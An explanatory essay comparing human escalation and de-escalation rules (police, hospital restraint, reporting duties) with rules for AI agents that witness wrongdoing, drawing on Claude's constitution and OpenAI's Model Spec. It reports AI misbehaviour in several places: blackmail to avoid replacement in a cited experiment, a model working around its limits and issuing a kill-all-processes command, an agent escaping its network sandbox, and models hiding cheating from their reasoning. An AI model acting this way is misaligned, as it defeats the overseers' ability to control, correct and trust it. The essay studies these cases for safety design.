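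In *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, Mowshowitz quotes a passage under which Claude should be a "transparent conscientious objector" when it declines to help. It doesn't have to give its reasons, but it must be open about not helping. This rules out continuing to work on the fraudster's accounts while deliberately doing a bad job. Mowshowitz thinks that being open about holding back is a good rule for people too.

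The constitution also covers cases where Claude's own chain of authority has gone wrong, for example because someone has stolen the model or Anthropic itself is engaged in extreme misconduct. Claude should then withdraw its help and become passive, but it still may not deceive anyone or resist shutdown. Even the worst wrongdoing by the people in charge therefore doesn't permit Claude to act more forcefully, whereas the police rule requires an officer to do so when a colleague is violent.

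### What OpenAI's Model Spec allows

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) barred models from "acting as an enforcer of laws or morality", giving whistleblowing and vigilantism as examples. Neither developers nor users could override this rule. A model could push back politely, like a conscientious employee, but it had to stay within the scope the user had agreed to, even if going outside it seemed to be in the user's interest.

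The 2025 text also barred a model from refusing a request unless the chain of command required it. The chain of command puts OpenAI's own rules first, then the developer's instructions, then the user's. A model could decline to help with a fraud because helping would break the higher rules, but it had less room than Claude to decline a lawful request that it merely thought was wrong.

OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains why the company doesn't want its models to pursue its goal of benefiting humanity on their own. If OpenAI trained them to decide which instructions to obey based on the company's own view of what is good for society, it would be judging morality on a very broad scale.

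OpenAI reserved one higher step, referral to the police, for its staff. Automated systems look for violations of its usage policies, and after a person has reviewed a case, the company may refer it if there is an imminent threat of serious physical harm or another severe risk to public safety. This policy looks a lot like the Tarasoff duty. It covers the patient who threatens a named victim, but probably not the invented supplier.

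In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec around five values, the first of which is faithfulness to human intent. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models increasingly need good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover, while staying faithful to human oversight. Under a new section on that oversight, as summarised in Cornelißen's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), the model should remain correctable, make errors and risks visible, and not evade monitoring, correction or shutdown.

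Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new texts and found them similar in philosophy and practice. Three of the changes he describes affect an agent that sees wrongdoing:

- The model should flag evidence that oversight has been compromised, and any disagreement it has with a decision. This gives it firmer grounds for speaking up.
- It should not get round a restriction by delegating the action or taking it indirectly. An agent that may not email a regulator therefore shouldn't ask another agent to do it.
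- The rule on controlling side effects has moved down to a level that the user can explicitly override.

The last change could matter when the user is the wrongdoer, because it weakens a rule that partly protects other people from what the user wants. Mowshowitz regrets the change but relays the view that it may make no practical difference. An honest agent with a dishonest user is a difficult case, and he also complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't teach the model what to do in difficult cases.

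The table sets out the two sets of rules as a ladder. The OpenAI column follows the 2025 text.

| Step | Claude's constitution | OpenAI's Model Spec |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the concern with the user | Open | Open |
| Decline openly | Open | Open if the chain of command requires it |
| Use a reporting channel set up in advance | Open if someone with authority has approved it | Open if the instructions include it |
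| Contact a regulator, the police or the press unasked | Closed for now | Closed |
| Lock people out or sabotage the work | Closed | Closed |

Both sets of rules let the agent ask the user about the suspicious payment and stop if continuing would help a fraud. They don't let it freeze the bank account or email the regulator. Since a question could tip off a dishonest user, it may be better for the agent to say openly that it won't finish the accounts while the payment is unexplained. It also mustn't hide the payment to make the books look tidy, so that an accountant or tax inspector can still find it later.

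These rules describe intended behaviour. OpenAI acknowledges that its working models don't yet fully follow the Model Spec, and the drug company test shows how much a few words of instruction can change what a model does.

### A false-alarm calculation

Much of the case for closing the upper steps comes down to arithmetic. All the numbers in this example are invented.

Suppose copies of one model do 10 million accounting tasks a month, and one task in 10,000, or 1,000 in total, contains evidence of serious fraud. The model detects 90% of these cases and falsely flags only 0.1% of the honest tasks.

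| | Tasks | Reports |
|---|---|---|
| Real fraud | 1,000 | 900 |
| No fraud | 9,999,000 | 9,999 |
| Total | 10,000,000 | 10,899 |

Only about 8% of the reports are true. For every fraud it exposes, the model accuses eleven honest companies or people, although it is right about 99.9% of the honest tasks it sees. In general, if *b* is the share of tasks that contain fraud, *s* the share of frauds the model recognises, and *f* its false-alarm rate, the share of true reports is

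*bs / (bs + (1 − b)f)*

For half the reports to be true, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from one in 1,000 to about one in 11,000. The share of true reports depends just as much on how common fraud is. If an investigator uses the same model on companies where one task in 100 contains fraud, about 90% of the model's reports are true. It might therefore make sense to let an agent report wrongdoing during a fraud investigation but not during ordinary bookkeeping.

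Reports can be worth making even when few of them are true. In 2022, American child protection agencies confirmed abuse or neglect for fewer than one in five of the children they looked into, according to federal figures, and few people conclude from this that teachers should stop reporting. On the invented figures, reporting does more good than harm if a true report prevents over eleven times as much harm as a false one causes. Hidden deaths in a drug trial could easily meet that test, but a padded expense claim would not.

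But the child protection system has staff who screen the reports before anyone is publicly accused. If each of the 10,899 reports took half an hour to check, the work would occupy 34 people full-time. A regulator that suddenly received this many emails from one model would probably start filtering them out, including the 900 true ones.

### Mistakes that repeat, and evidence that someone planted

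The calculation treats false alarms as independent, but the model's copies share its mistakes, so the calculation makes the model look safer than it is. If a popular payroll program labels transfers so that they look like payments to a shell company, the model could accuse thousands of users in the same week.

False alarms can also be deliberate. Anyone who knows that an agent will email the police when it reads about a crime can put a forged memo where a rival's agent will find it. OpenAI's 2025 text addresses part of this risk by instructing models not to let moral appeals in low-authority content change how they apply the rules. Its example is a warning that thousands of people will die, but a real warning may look exactly the same. Models can also misjudge basic facts about their situation even when nobody has faked the evidence, as some did in cybersecurity tests in 2026 when they mistook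 real companies' systems for simulated ones.

People who might lose their jobs for reporting wrongdoing usually wait until they are fairly sure, and many never report it. Their fear suppresses some true reports and presumably a lot of false ones. An AI agent has no such fear, so a rule has to limit its reports instead.

### What closing the upper steps costs

Someone who wants to commit fraud with the help of ten clerks has to worry that any of them might report it. That worry largely disappears if agents do the clerks' work and never contact an outsider. The agents may decline to help, but the fraudster can give each one a small, innocent-looking part of the job. This seems the best argument against the present rules, and it gets stronger as agents take over more office work, because a society that relies on insiders to expose wrongdoing would slowly lose them.

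The Tarasoff case is also uncomfortable for anyone who favours a strict ban on unapproved action. The psychologist raised his concern, referred it to people with more authority, and stopped when his superior told him to, as the rules for agents would recommend. The court thought that wasn't enough when a particular person's life was in danger and a warning could have reached her.

An agent that reads the same threat could at least urge the user to call the police, but that is useless if the user is the one making the threat. It seems reasonable to treat imminent danger to life differently from fraud, as the human duties do, and to report it quickly to a person who can act. OpenAI's arrangement does roughly this without letting the model decide whether to call the police.

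### A channel outside the chain of command

Both sets of rules permit a reporting channel that somebody has set up in advance. Organisations already run such channels to reduce insider risk, the danger that a person with legitimate access will misuse it. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026) applies the same idea to AI models, which may also use their authorised access for a purpose the organisation never intended. An agent that emails confidential files to a journalist to expose wrongdoing is hard to tell apart from one that leaks them for another reason. A company's security team would have to treat both as a breach, but not a report sent through an approved channel.

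Gomez (2025), in *Adapting Insider Risk Mitigations for Agentic Misalignment*, tested whether an escalation channel changes what models do. The experiment reused a scenario from Anthropic researchers in which a model handling a company's email learns that an executive plans to replace it and is having an affair. The model can use the affair to blackmail him. Gomez ran 66,600 samples across ten models, with different safeguards in place.

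| Safeguard | Blackmail rate |
|---|---|
| None | 38.73% |
| Escalation channel | 1.21% |
| Escalation channel and compliance bulletins | 0.85% |

The channel was run from outside the chain of command and guaranteed a pause and an independent review. It cut blackmail by about 97%. The bulletins, which were emails reminding staff of the company's rules, added little.

The reduction is impressive for something so easy to add, and it fits the finding that models report to outsiders less when they have more tools and a clearer workflow. But the model in this scenario is defending its own position or goal, rather than patients or shareholders, and a model might be less likely to wait for a review when lives appear to be at stake. All the samples also come from variations on one story. Nobody seems to have tried the same channel in the drug company scenario, an obvious next experiment.

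A guaranteed pause probably matters a great deal, because without one, an agent that reports a plan to destroy data on 14 November has reason to think the reviewers will be too late, and a more severe step starts to look necessary. If the pause is guaranteed, the milder step works, so the agent can't claim that only the press could have prevented the destruction.

For the small company, the channel could simply be permission for the agent to send one kind of message to the firm's outside accountant. The agent would attach the payment record, state what it had and hadn't checked, and accuse nobody. If reviewers like this accountant dismissed 95% of the false alarms in the invented example and kept 90% of the true ones, 62% of the reports they passed on would be true, compared with 8% before review.

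The company has to set up the reporting channel, and a dishonest owner will leave it out or direct the messages to a relative. A law could require an independent channel for agents in certain jobs, as some laws already do for human staff. Without such a law, the agent's developer could run one, but every customer's agent could then send private records to a technology company, and the developer would have to decide which kinds of wrongdoing counted. Limiting reports to serious and imminent physical harm would keep the developer from judging its customers' morals in general, but someone else would then have to discover frauds such as the invented supplier.

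## How an intervention is ended

If an agent reports a suspected fraud and its work stops while someone investigates, the investigator eventually has to decide whether the work can resume. A nurse who has helped restrain a patient similarly has to decide, sometimes within minutes, whether to release them. The danger that justified an intervention may have passed, so the reasons for starting it don't settle when to stop, and ending it needs separate rules.

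### Releasing a restrained patient

The Code of Federal Regulations requires hospital staff to end a restraint "at the earliest possible time", even if the order authorising it has hours left. Hospitals must train staff to recognise changes in behaviour that show a restraint is no longer needed. Trained staff check on the patient at intervals set by the hospital. If they restrain a patient and also lock him in a room alone, they must watch him continuously, either in person or over video and audio from close by.

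The regulation also makes a restraint easier to end than to start. Only certain practitioners can order one, but ending it doesn't require an order, so a nurse can release a patient who has calmed down without first contacting a doctor.

Staff can disagree about what "earliest possible" means. One nurse might release a patient as soon as he stops struggling, while another might want half an hour of quiet. Release criteria reduce the guesswork by describing in advance the behaviour that will end the restraint. The federal regulation doesn't require staff to tell the patient what the criteria are. But the Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, has said in its standards for behavioural health care that staff should explain as early as they can why they are using restraint and what behaviour will end it.

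The criterion for ending restraint should concern safety, for example that the patient can talk to a nurse without threatening anyone. Staff should not require an apology, because hospitals may not use restraint as discipline and a patient can be furious without being dangerous. Telling him the criterion gives him a way to end the restraint and makes it harder for staff to ask for more once he has met it. He may be too distressed to take it in the first time, so staff should repeat it.

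An agent that interferes with other people's work needs release criteria too. If it pauses a runaway process on a shared server, it should record what will end the pause, such as a certain amount of free disk space, and tell the owner of the process. It should also hand the job of resuming the process to something that will outlast its own task. A nurse hands patients over at the end of a shift, but an agent's run may end with the process still paused and nobody aware of it.

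### Recovery and relapse

Patients in stepped care seldom go back down the steps one at a time. Someone who recovers during intensive therapy usually leaves the service without first moving to guided self-help.

Coming off antidepressants is more gradual. NICE's guideline on depression advises reducing the dose in stages, for example by half each time, and making the next cut only once any withdrawal symptoms have gone or become tolerable. Each reduction tests whether the patient can manage with less. A patient who can't may go back to the previous dose.

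Stopping a treatment has to be tested because feeling well on it doesn't show that someone will stay well without it. Lewis and colleagues (2021), in *Maintenance or Discontinuation of Antidepressants in Primary Care*, studied 478 British patients who had taken antidepressants for a long time and felt well enough to consider stopping. Half of them, chosen at random, came off the drug gradually without knowing it. Within a year, 56% of that group had relapsed, compared with 39% of those who stayed on it. Stopping was clearly riskier, but 44% of those who stopped did not relapse, so keeping everyone on the drug would have treated many people for longer than they needed. All of the patients felt well at the start, so feeling well could not show who would relapse after stopping.

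### The Critical Decision-Making Model

Police officers can step down in the middle of an encounter, and some now learn a method for it. PERF adapted its Critical Decision-Making Model from one used by British police. It has five steps:

1. Find out what is happening.
2. Judge how dangerous it is, and to whom.
3. Check what the law and the department's rules allow.
4. Compare the possible responses and choose one.
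5. Carry it out, then look again at the result.

At the last step, if the action hasn't resolved the situation or the facts have changed, the officer collects information again and reconsiders each step. The model doesn't require the next action to be more forceful than the last.

PERF contrasts this with how an officer might use a force continuum when a suicidal person is holding a knife. The officer might respond to the knife with a Taser and, if that fails, a gun. An officer using the loop would try to gain distance and cover, slow things down, and ask the person about something good in their life. The contrast is a little unfair, because a force continuum also lets officers reduce force when resistance falls. But a person who is still holding a knife hasn't lowered their resistance, so the officer has no reason under the continuum to step back.

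Sometimes the best option is to leave. Cathy Lanier, a former police chief in Washington, D.C., gives the example of a traffic stop that turns into a tense struggle over an arrest. The officer already has the driver's licence and number plate, so if there is no immediate threat to the public, the officer can leave, get a warrant and make the arrest another day. An agent that meets resistance halfway through a task could often postpone it too, because many of its deadlines can be moved.

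### Two trials of de-escalation training

The model is part of ICAT (Integrating Communications, Assessment, and Tactics), PERF's course for dealing with people who are behaving erratically and have no gun. Officers also learn to recognise a mental health crisis, listen, work as a team and use time and distance.

CrimeSolutions, a US Department of Justice site that rates crime programmes, describes a randomised trial of ICAT training in Louisville, Kentucky. Robin Engel and colleagues used a stepped-wedge design, in which every group eventually gets the training, in random order. They sorted the city's nine patrol divisions into three similar groups and drew lots for when each would attend during 2019.

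| Divisions | Start of 2019 | 18 May | 1 September | 1 December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 6 and 8 | Untrained | Trained | Trained | Trained |
| 4, 5 and 7 | Untrained | Untrained | Trained | Trained |
| 2, 3 and 9 | Untrained | Untrained | Untrained | Trained |

The trained area of the table grows in steps, which gives the design its name. At each date, the researchers can compare a trained group with its own past and with the groups still waiting. If use of force fell citywide that summer for some other reason, it would fall in the waiting divisions too, and the comparison would remove most of that effect.

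Engel explained to PERF that an ordinary trial wouldn't have worked because a police department expects to train everyone, especially if the training helps. Training one officer may also affect an untrained officer on the same patrol. Randomising only the timing lets the department train everyone, and randomising whole divisions helps keep trained and untrained officers apart in the meantime.

A replication in Indianapolis, *Evaluation of Integrating Communications, Assessment, and Tactics (ICAT) Training* (2025), used the same design across six districts with half the hours.

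| | Louisville | Indianapolis |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 16 hours | 8 hours |
| Officers trained | 1,049 | 1,563 |
| People subjected to force | Down 28.1% | Down 19.6% |
| Injuries to the public | Down 26.3% | Down 25.2% |
| Injuries to officers | Down 36.0% | No significant rise |

Louisville officers used force on 458 people in 2018, so a fall of 28.1% would mean about 130 fewer people a year. The result held after Engel accounted for changes in arrests, which she had first suspected were the cause, as it did in Indianapolis. The evidence for restrictive policies is weaker, since the broadest comparison didn't link them to less force.

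The drop in officer injuries is less certain, because Louisville had recorded only 80 in the baseline year and the second trial didn't repeat the improvement. But that trial found no sign that de-escalation puts officers at greater risk, which is the usual worry.

A stepped-wedge trial also gets weaker towards the end. Louisville had no untrained divisions left for comparison after November 2019, but the data ran until April 2020, when the pandemic had already begun. The trials provide little evidence on whether the effect lasts. In Indianapolis, officers' attitudes improved immediately, but many of the gains later faded. In Louisville, the decision-making model was among the parts of the training that faded more, and sergeants liked the course but did little to reinforce it on the street.

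The fall in force is therefore hard to credit to the loop in particular. Both trials mainly counted how many people had force used on them at all, and ending force sooner would not reduce that count. Engel did report that force in Louisville became less severe, but this may be because officers stepped down sooner or because they started with less force.

A similar fading can happen in AI agents within a single task. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company's models got worse at remembering instructions as runs grew longer, and that training them specifically on this helped. An agent working for days would probably benefit from periodically returning to the first step of the loop to reread what the user asked for and check what has changed.

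### Safewards

Hospitals have also tested de-escalation in randomized trials. One program tested this way is Safewards, a set of ten methods for acute psychiatric wards. For example, staff and patients agree on how to treat each other, and staff learn better ways to refuse a request, break bad news and calm someone who is getting angry.

Len Bowers and colleagues (2015) tested Safewards on 31 wards at 15 English hospitals. They randomly assigned some wards to Safewards and the rest to a programme for improving staff's physical health, so that every ward had something new to do. At the end of each shift, staff filled in a checklist of conflict (such as aggression, self-harm and running away) and containment (such as extra medication, close observation, seclusion and restraint).

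On shifts with incidents, Safewards reduced conflict by 15.0% and containment by 26.4% relative to the other wards. These figures imply roughly 13% less containment per conflict, so staff seem to have reacted more mildly as well as having less to react to. However, the ranges around both figures are wide, and the people filling in the checklists were the ones using the methods. Like the police trials, this one counted events, so it can't show whether staff released patients any sooner.

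### Restrictions that loosen again

An overseer who restricts an agent also has to decide when to lift the restriction. Hospital staff have to justify every further minute of restraint because the patient has a right to be free. That rule doesn't transfer directly to an agent, which has no comparable right to delete files. But its users still lose something while it can't work, and they will look for ways to turn off restrictions that last too long.

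*The Controllability Trap* (Sahoo, 2026) proposes a system that automatically tightens and loosens restrictions on military agents. It scores human control from 0 to 1 on six measures, including whether corrections change what the agent does and how recently the operator confirmed its state. The overall score is the lowest of the six, so one low score is enough to trigger a restriction.

| Control score | Level | What the agent may do |
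|---|---|---|
| Above 0.8 | Normal | Continue, with routine monitoring |
| 0.6–0.8 | Elevated | Continue, with more checks |
| 0.4–0.6 | Restricted | Take reversible actions only |
| 0.2–0.4 | Minimal | Protect itself; anything else needs explicit approval |
| Below 0.2 | Safe state | Follow a preset safe behaviour |

In an invented example, eight surveillance drones start with a score of 0.92. An enemy feeds them false sensor data, and the score drops to 0.64. The commander tells them to ignore the false target, but one drone only partly complies. When the score falls to 0.58, all eight lose the power to do anything irreversible. The commander then resets the drone's beliefs and flags the bad sensor. A test command shows that the drone now responds to corrections, which raises the score to 0.71. After a scheduled check, the score reaches 0.86. The drones return to normal 22 minutes after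 the attack.

The recovery rests on evidence that someone has removed the cause, and the test command is a good idea because the drone can't tell it from a routine order. But the example doesn't explain how another of the six measures, the share left of an allowance for irreversible actions, rose from 0.71 after the reset to 0.86. Those actions can't be undone, so the share could rise that much only if the commander roughly doubled the allowance. The system lets commanders top it up, but the example doesn't mention anyone doing so. That decision deserves more attention, because the commander is choosing how much more damage to risk, and better control over the drones doesn't settle that choice.

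The scheme also uses the same thresholds for restricting and releasing an agent, so one whose score wavers around 0.6 would keep losing and regaining its permissions. Thermostats avoid this problem by switching on and off at slightly different temperatures. Similarly, the system could restrict an agent when its score falls below 0.6 and release it only after the score has stayed above 0.7 for some time. The scheme is still a proposal, and nobody has calibrated its scores on real agents.

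### A level that mostly rises

*SLIP & ETHICS* (Kim, 2026) presents the Staged Layers of Intervention Protocol (SLIP), built for a Korean journaling app that looks for signs of distress in people's diaries. SLIP has three responses: none, soft (a gentle question, perhaps about sleep) and hard (crisis resources for the user and an internal alert).

Each entry goes through four stages. Fixed rules first set a level from the emotional intensity and energy of the writing. Warning signs such as hopelessness can then raise it. Next, a second AI model reads any entry that looks suspicious. Finally, the system considers the past seven days. Any stage can keep or raise the level, but only the second model can lower it, and it has to give reasons.

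Kim included that exception so that the app wouldn't treat excitement as illness. One user wrote so energetically about a creative project that the rules called for a soft response, but the model released the entry because the energy was directed at a goal. It released all five such entries in real use. The writers weren't clinically assessed, so we can't tell whether those decisions were right.

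SLIP failed more seriously on a synthetic diary, doing nothing for eight days in a row while the fictional author slept two to four hours a night, spent impulsively and stopped taking medication. The first rules didn't flag these entries, so the second model never received them, and the release exception played no part. After Kim added tags for these signs, the strongest model tested caught six of the eight days.

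The level can fall from one day to the next because the app assesses each entry afresh, but a clear entry soon after a hard response still gets a soft one. Three soft days in a row also trigger a hard response. If these precautionary soft responses count towards the three, one crisis could keep a recovered user on alert indefinitely. The tests don't resolve this. One synthetic diary got 25 soft responses and one hard response over 31 entries. If those entries were daily, the three-day rule can't have worked as described.

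SLIP's one-way rule makes sense within a single entry. The stages examine the same text, and a check that happens to miss a danger shouldn't cancel one that found it. Over time the evidence changes, and a level that never fell would collect every false alarm. Suppose a monitor wrongly flags a well-behaved agent on one day in 100. If restrictions never lift, the chance that the agent is under one after 100 days is

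*1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 63%*

If each restriction lasts three days, the agent spends only about 3% of its time restricted, so the developer can intervene early. If restrictions were permanent, the developer would have to make the monitor much less sensitive to keep the agent usable, and would miss more real problems.

### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI has ended restrictions on its own models more than once. In the long-horizon case, it stopped internal use of a model that had been working around its limits. It built new tests from the failures, retrained the model, and added a monitor that follows a whole run and can pause it. It then replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more misbehavior than the earlier ones, and OpenAI restored limited access. Several weeks later, it had seen no serious attempt to get around them.

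OpenAI judged everything the safeguards missed to be of low severity. That rating seems too low for one of the misses, a command to kill every process the model had permission to kill. The command failed only because it timed out, and on a shared server it could have stopped a colleague's week of work.

A larger pause followed in September 2026. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 reports in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) that an agent in training used a fault in the network settings to send a question to an outside chatbot on 20 September. A monitor detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but stopping the job took two and a half hours. OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October while it looked for the cause and added blocks at two independent layers.

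During the pause, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run of this kind. According to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*, OpenAI had barred internet access by the time it announced in late October that training had resumed, so the models didn't regain all the access they'd had before.

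OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, sets out the arrangements now in force. According to the summary in EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), teams of models continually try to break out of the training environment, and the system automatically pauses the work if a model reaches the internet. A central control can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order, and the output also stops if the control fails. Models must pass one safety review before they move from research to staff use, and another before public release.

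The automatic pause probably matters more than the 35 seconds, because most of the delay in September came after a person had started looking. It also makes stopping much faster than restarting, which took eleven days and a human decision. The hospital rule instead requires an order to start the intervention. The difference seems right because the danger here is ending the intervention too soon rather than too late. The company doesn't claim its barriers are unbreakable. It also decides for itself when to restart, and it loses money while training is stopped.

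### What should restore an agent's permissions

Suppose the agent on the shared server deleted a colleague's folder, and the company took away its permission to delete. A month without another deletion doesn't prove that the agent has improved, because it couldn't delete anything. The agent is in the same position as the patients who felt well while still taking the drug. Good behaviour under a restriction can justify loosening the restriction a little, but someone then has to test how the agent behaves.

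The company should first find the cause. If the agent took "free up space" as consent to delete anything, the company has to change the agent's instructions or training and then replay the original situation. One clean replay isn't enough. OpenAI notes that a replay may not reproduce the original behaviour, because the reconstruction is imperfect and partly random. An unfixed agent that deletes the folder in one run out of 20 still has a 36% chance of passing 20 replays, though its chance of passing 60 is below 5%. The company should also vary the details between replays, or it will learn only that the agent now leaves that particular folder alone.

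Permissions can then be restored in stages, much as an antidepressant dose is reduced in stages. The agent might start by moving files into a thirty-day quarantine, then delete its own temporary files, and later delete other people's files with approval each time. A failure at any stage would send it back to the previous one. A new version of the model should probably repeat the replays, because the old results came from a different model.

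The person who decides when to lift a restriction should not be someone whose work is waiting for the agent, and should give little weight to the agent's own assurance that it has improved. Users should know the release criteria, as a patient should, so they can plan around the restriction. The agent can know the criteria too, but not the test cases, because a developer could then end up training it to pass only those.

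A company with many teams could also use the stepped-wedge design. It would restore the permission to one team's agents at a time, in random order, and compare them with the agents that don't have it yet. Serious deletions would probably be too rare to show a difference, so the company would have to count something more common, such as how often its automated check blocks a command.

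## Recording reasons and reviewing them afterwards

A company can count how often its automated check blocks an agent only if something records each block. Having to write a reason for a severe step can make someone think before acting, a reviewer can use the record as evidence, and an organisation with enough records can learn from them and change its rules. Agents will probably gain less than people from having to write a reason, and their stated reasons are unreliable evidence. But developers can learn far more from an agent's records than a hospital can from a nurse's notes.

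### What hospital staff write after a restraint

The restraint rule in the Code of Federal Regulations requires the patient's medical record to cover:

- the patient's behaviour, and the intervention staff used;
- the condition or symptoms that warranted it;
- any less restrictive alternatives staff tried;
- the patient's response, including the reason for continuing;
- the one-hour evaluation in person, if the patient was violent or self-destructive.

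If a nurse writes "agitated, restrained for safety" about a man who attacked another patient, a reviewer has nothing specific to check, because the entry gives only the nurse's conclusion. If the nurse writes that the man punched another patient twice and ignored two requests to step back, the reviewer can ask the other patient or watch the ward's camera footage. The rule sets no deadline for these entries, so staff may write them after they know the outcome.

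If a patient dies during restraint or seclusion, or within 24 hours of release, the hospital must report the death to the federal government by the end of the next business day after learning of it. It must also report the death of a patient who dies within a week of release if it is reasonable to assume that the restraint contributed, for example by restricting the patient's breathing. If staff used only soft cloth wrist restraints and no seclusion, and the patient died during restraint or in the next 24 hours, they instead record the death in an internal log within seven days and show the log to inspectors on request.

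For the first 24 hours, the hospital doesn't have to decide whether the restraint caused the death. This is good because the people best placed to judge the cause are also the people who might be blamed for it. Similarly, a company could have software report every deletion outside an agent's own project, without first asking the agent whether the deletion did any harm.

England's Mental Health Units (Use of Force) Act 2018 requires more than the American rule. It is known as Seni's Law after Olaseni Lewis, who died in 2010 after police officers restrained him in a London psychiatric hospital. Units must record all but negligible force, including its type and duration, who used it, what they did to avoid it, and patient characteristics such as age and ethnicity. Units keep the records for three years, and the government publishes national statistics every year. These statistics let outsiders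 see whether staff restrain some groups more than others, which they can't learn from the single-patient files kept under the American rule. Police officers who come to help on a ward must also wear a body camera and keep it recording where practicable, so reviewers don't have to rely only on written accounts from people on the ward.

### Do officers behave differently when they have to report?

The best evidence on this comes from a rule about guns that officers point but don't fire. *Progress toward national estimates of police use of force*, an analysis of a 2013 national survey of American police agencies, found that 96.4% required officers to document firearm use and more than 87% required it for tactics without a weapon, but only about 46% required a report every time an officer drew a gun.

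Jay Jennings and Meghan Rubado (2017) tested whether that requirement was linked to fewer deaths, and described the results on the political science site Good Authority. They used 5,141 fatal police shootings from 2000 to 2015 to estimate death rates for more than 1,100 departments, then compared the rates with each department's policies and its city's population. Departments with the reporting rule had significantly lower rates, and no other policy they examined was linked to a significant difference. They estimate that at least 40 fewer people would have died over the period if the ten departments with the highest rates had adopted the rule. They found no link between the rule and the number of officers killed.

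Jennings and Rubado say that this doesn't show that the rule saves lives. A chief who wants fewer shootings may introduce the reports along with better training and closer supervision. Jennings and Rubado's interviews also suggest that the departments most committed to good practice are the most likely to have the rule. In addition, the survey recorded policies in 2013, but the death counts start in 2000, so some departments may have adopted the rule after many of their counted deaths had occurred.

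Following one department over time avoids the differences between cities. Shjarback and colleagues (2021), in *Can police shootings be reduced by requiring officers to document when they...*, examined Dallas, which introduced the rule in January 2013. They give the main figures in an op-ed reproduced on the blog Grits for Breakfast (2021).

| | 2003–2012 | 2013–2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Police shootings per year | 15.3 | 13.0 |
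| Share in which the officer mistook something else for a gun | 18% | 4% |

The share in the second row includes only cases in which the person had a gun or the officer thought they did. Officers were not injured more often after the change.

The fall in mistaken shootings fits the idea that the rule made officers slower to draw and gave them longer to look. But Dallas had only about 78 shootings in the later period, so 4% is at most three people. The drop in the yearly average is weak evidence on its own, because two averages would differ by this much about a quarter of the time if shootings happened at random at a steady rate. The statistically significant result was a gradual decline that began in late 2015, almost three years after the rule. Officers may have needed time to change their habits, or something else may have changed. For example, a gunman killed five Dallas officers in July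 2016, which could have affected how the others worked. The study had no comparison city to help distinguish these explanations.

New York had a much larger drop. PERF (2020) reports 994 shooting incidents in 1972, when the city tightened its firearms policy, and 665 the next year. But as Fyfe (1979) explains in *Administrative interventions on police shooting discretion*, the city introduced stricter rules and a new review procedure together, so nobody can say how much of the drop came from officers knowing that someone would examine each shot.

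On balance, reporting rules probably reduce shootings somewhat, and there is no sign that they endanger officers. The mechanism is less clear. Jennings and Rubado suggest that officers see the rule as evidence that their department is serious about avoiding force, and that some hesitate to point a gun because they don't want the paperwork.

### Who reads the reports

In American police departments, the officer's own supervisor has traditionally investigated a use of force and sent the findings up the chain of command, where each level approves or amends them. The supervisor knows the officer and the area, but has to keep working with the officer and may have given the order that led to the incident. Some departments use a central unit instead, such as internal affairs. A death may also lead to a board of inquiry and a separate criminal investigation. In England and Wales, police forces must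 refer deaths and serious injuries after contact with officers to the Independent Office for Police Conduct.

A reviewer also needs something to check the report against, because the person under review wrote it. UPI (2019) reported that when Phoenix introduced a rule on pointing guns, supervisors could compare the officer's entry with body-camera footage.

IT departments often review failures without assigning blame. John Allspaw, an engineer at the online marketplace Etsy, popularised this practice in a 2012 essay on "blameless" reviews. The engineer who caused an outage describes what they did, what they saw and what they expected to happen, and the company promises not to punish them for it. The reviewers then ask why the engineer's actions made sense at the time. They produce a timeline, a set of contributing causes and a list of fixes, each assigned to someone. Allspaw argues that engineers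 who fear for their jobs leave out the details that would prevent the next outage.

Reviewing mistakes without punishing the people who made them seems right when the mistakes are honest, although the evidence comes mostly from the experience of companies that do it. It suits policing less well. When an officer has killed someone, the family is entitled to know whether the officer broke the law, and a promise of no consequences would be indefensible. A department can hold separate reviews for discipline and for learning, but officers may reasonably doubt that what they say in one will stay out of the other.

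Nothing is lost if a review doesn't blame the agent, since there is nobody to punish. But the engineer who switched off the approval prompts, or the manager who gave the agent administrator rights, has the same reasons as anyone else to keep quiet.

### Paperwork is a weak brake on an agent

An officer may leave a gun in its holster to avoid filling in a form, but an agent can write a page of reasons in seconds without finding it tedious, and it has no career that a bad report could damage. Neither explanation that Jennings and Rubado suggest depends on the quality of what officers write, so a company can't expect the same effect just by adding a field for the agent's reasons.

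Writing might still help an agent think, since extra reasoning improved the decisions of one of the two models that DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tried it on. The wording of the box probably matters. An agent asked why the folder should be deleted will supply an argument for deleting it, whereas an agent asked for the owner's name and the account record that shows it has to look something up, and may find that it can't. The harness, the software that runs the agent's commands, could then refuse the deletion until it has confirmed the answer. This check would restrain the agent more reliably than hoping that it will reflect.

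### When the stated reason didn't drive the action

Current models usually write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act. This record can leave out the real cause of a decision, even though it is detailed and the model writes it at the time.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) asked models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. These models are old now, but the design is useful because the researchers knew the hint had changed the answer. A reviewer who read only the reasoning would usually have got the cause wrong.

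Grading the reasons can make this worse. In another 2025 experiment, OpenAI researchers penalised a model in training whenever its reasoning mentioned cheating on a task. The model learned to cheat without mentioning it. A company that rewards its agents for sensible-looking records would probably teach them to leave misconduct out of those records too.

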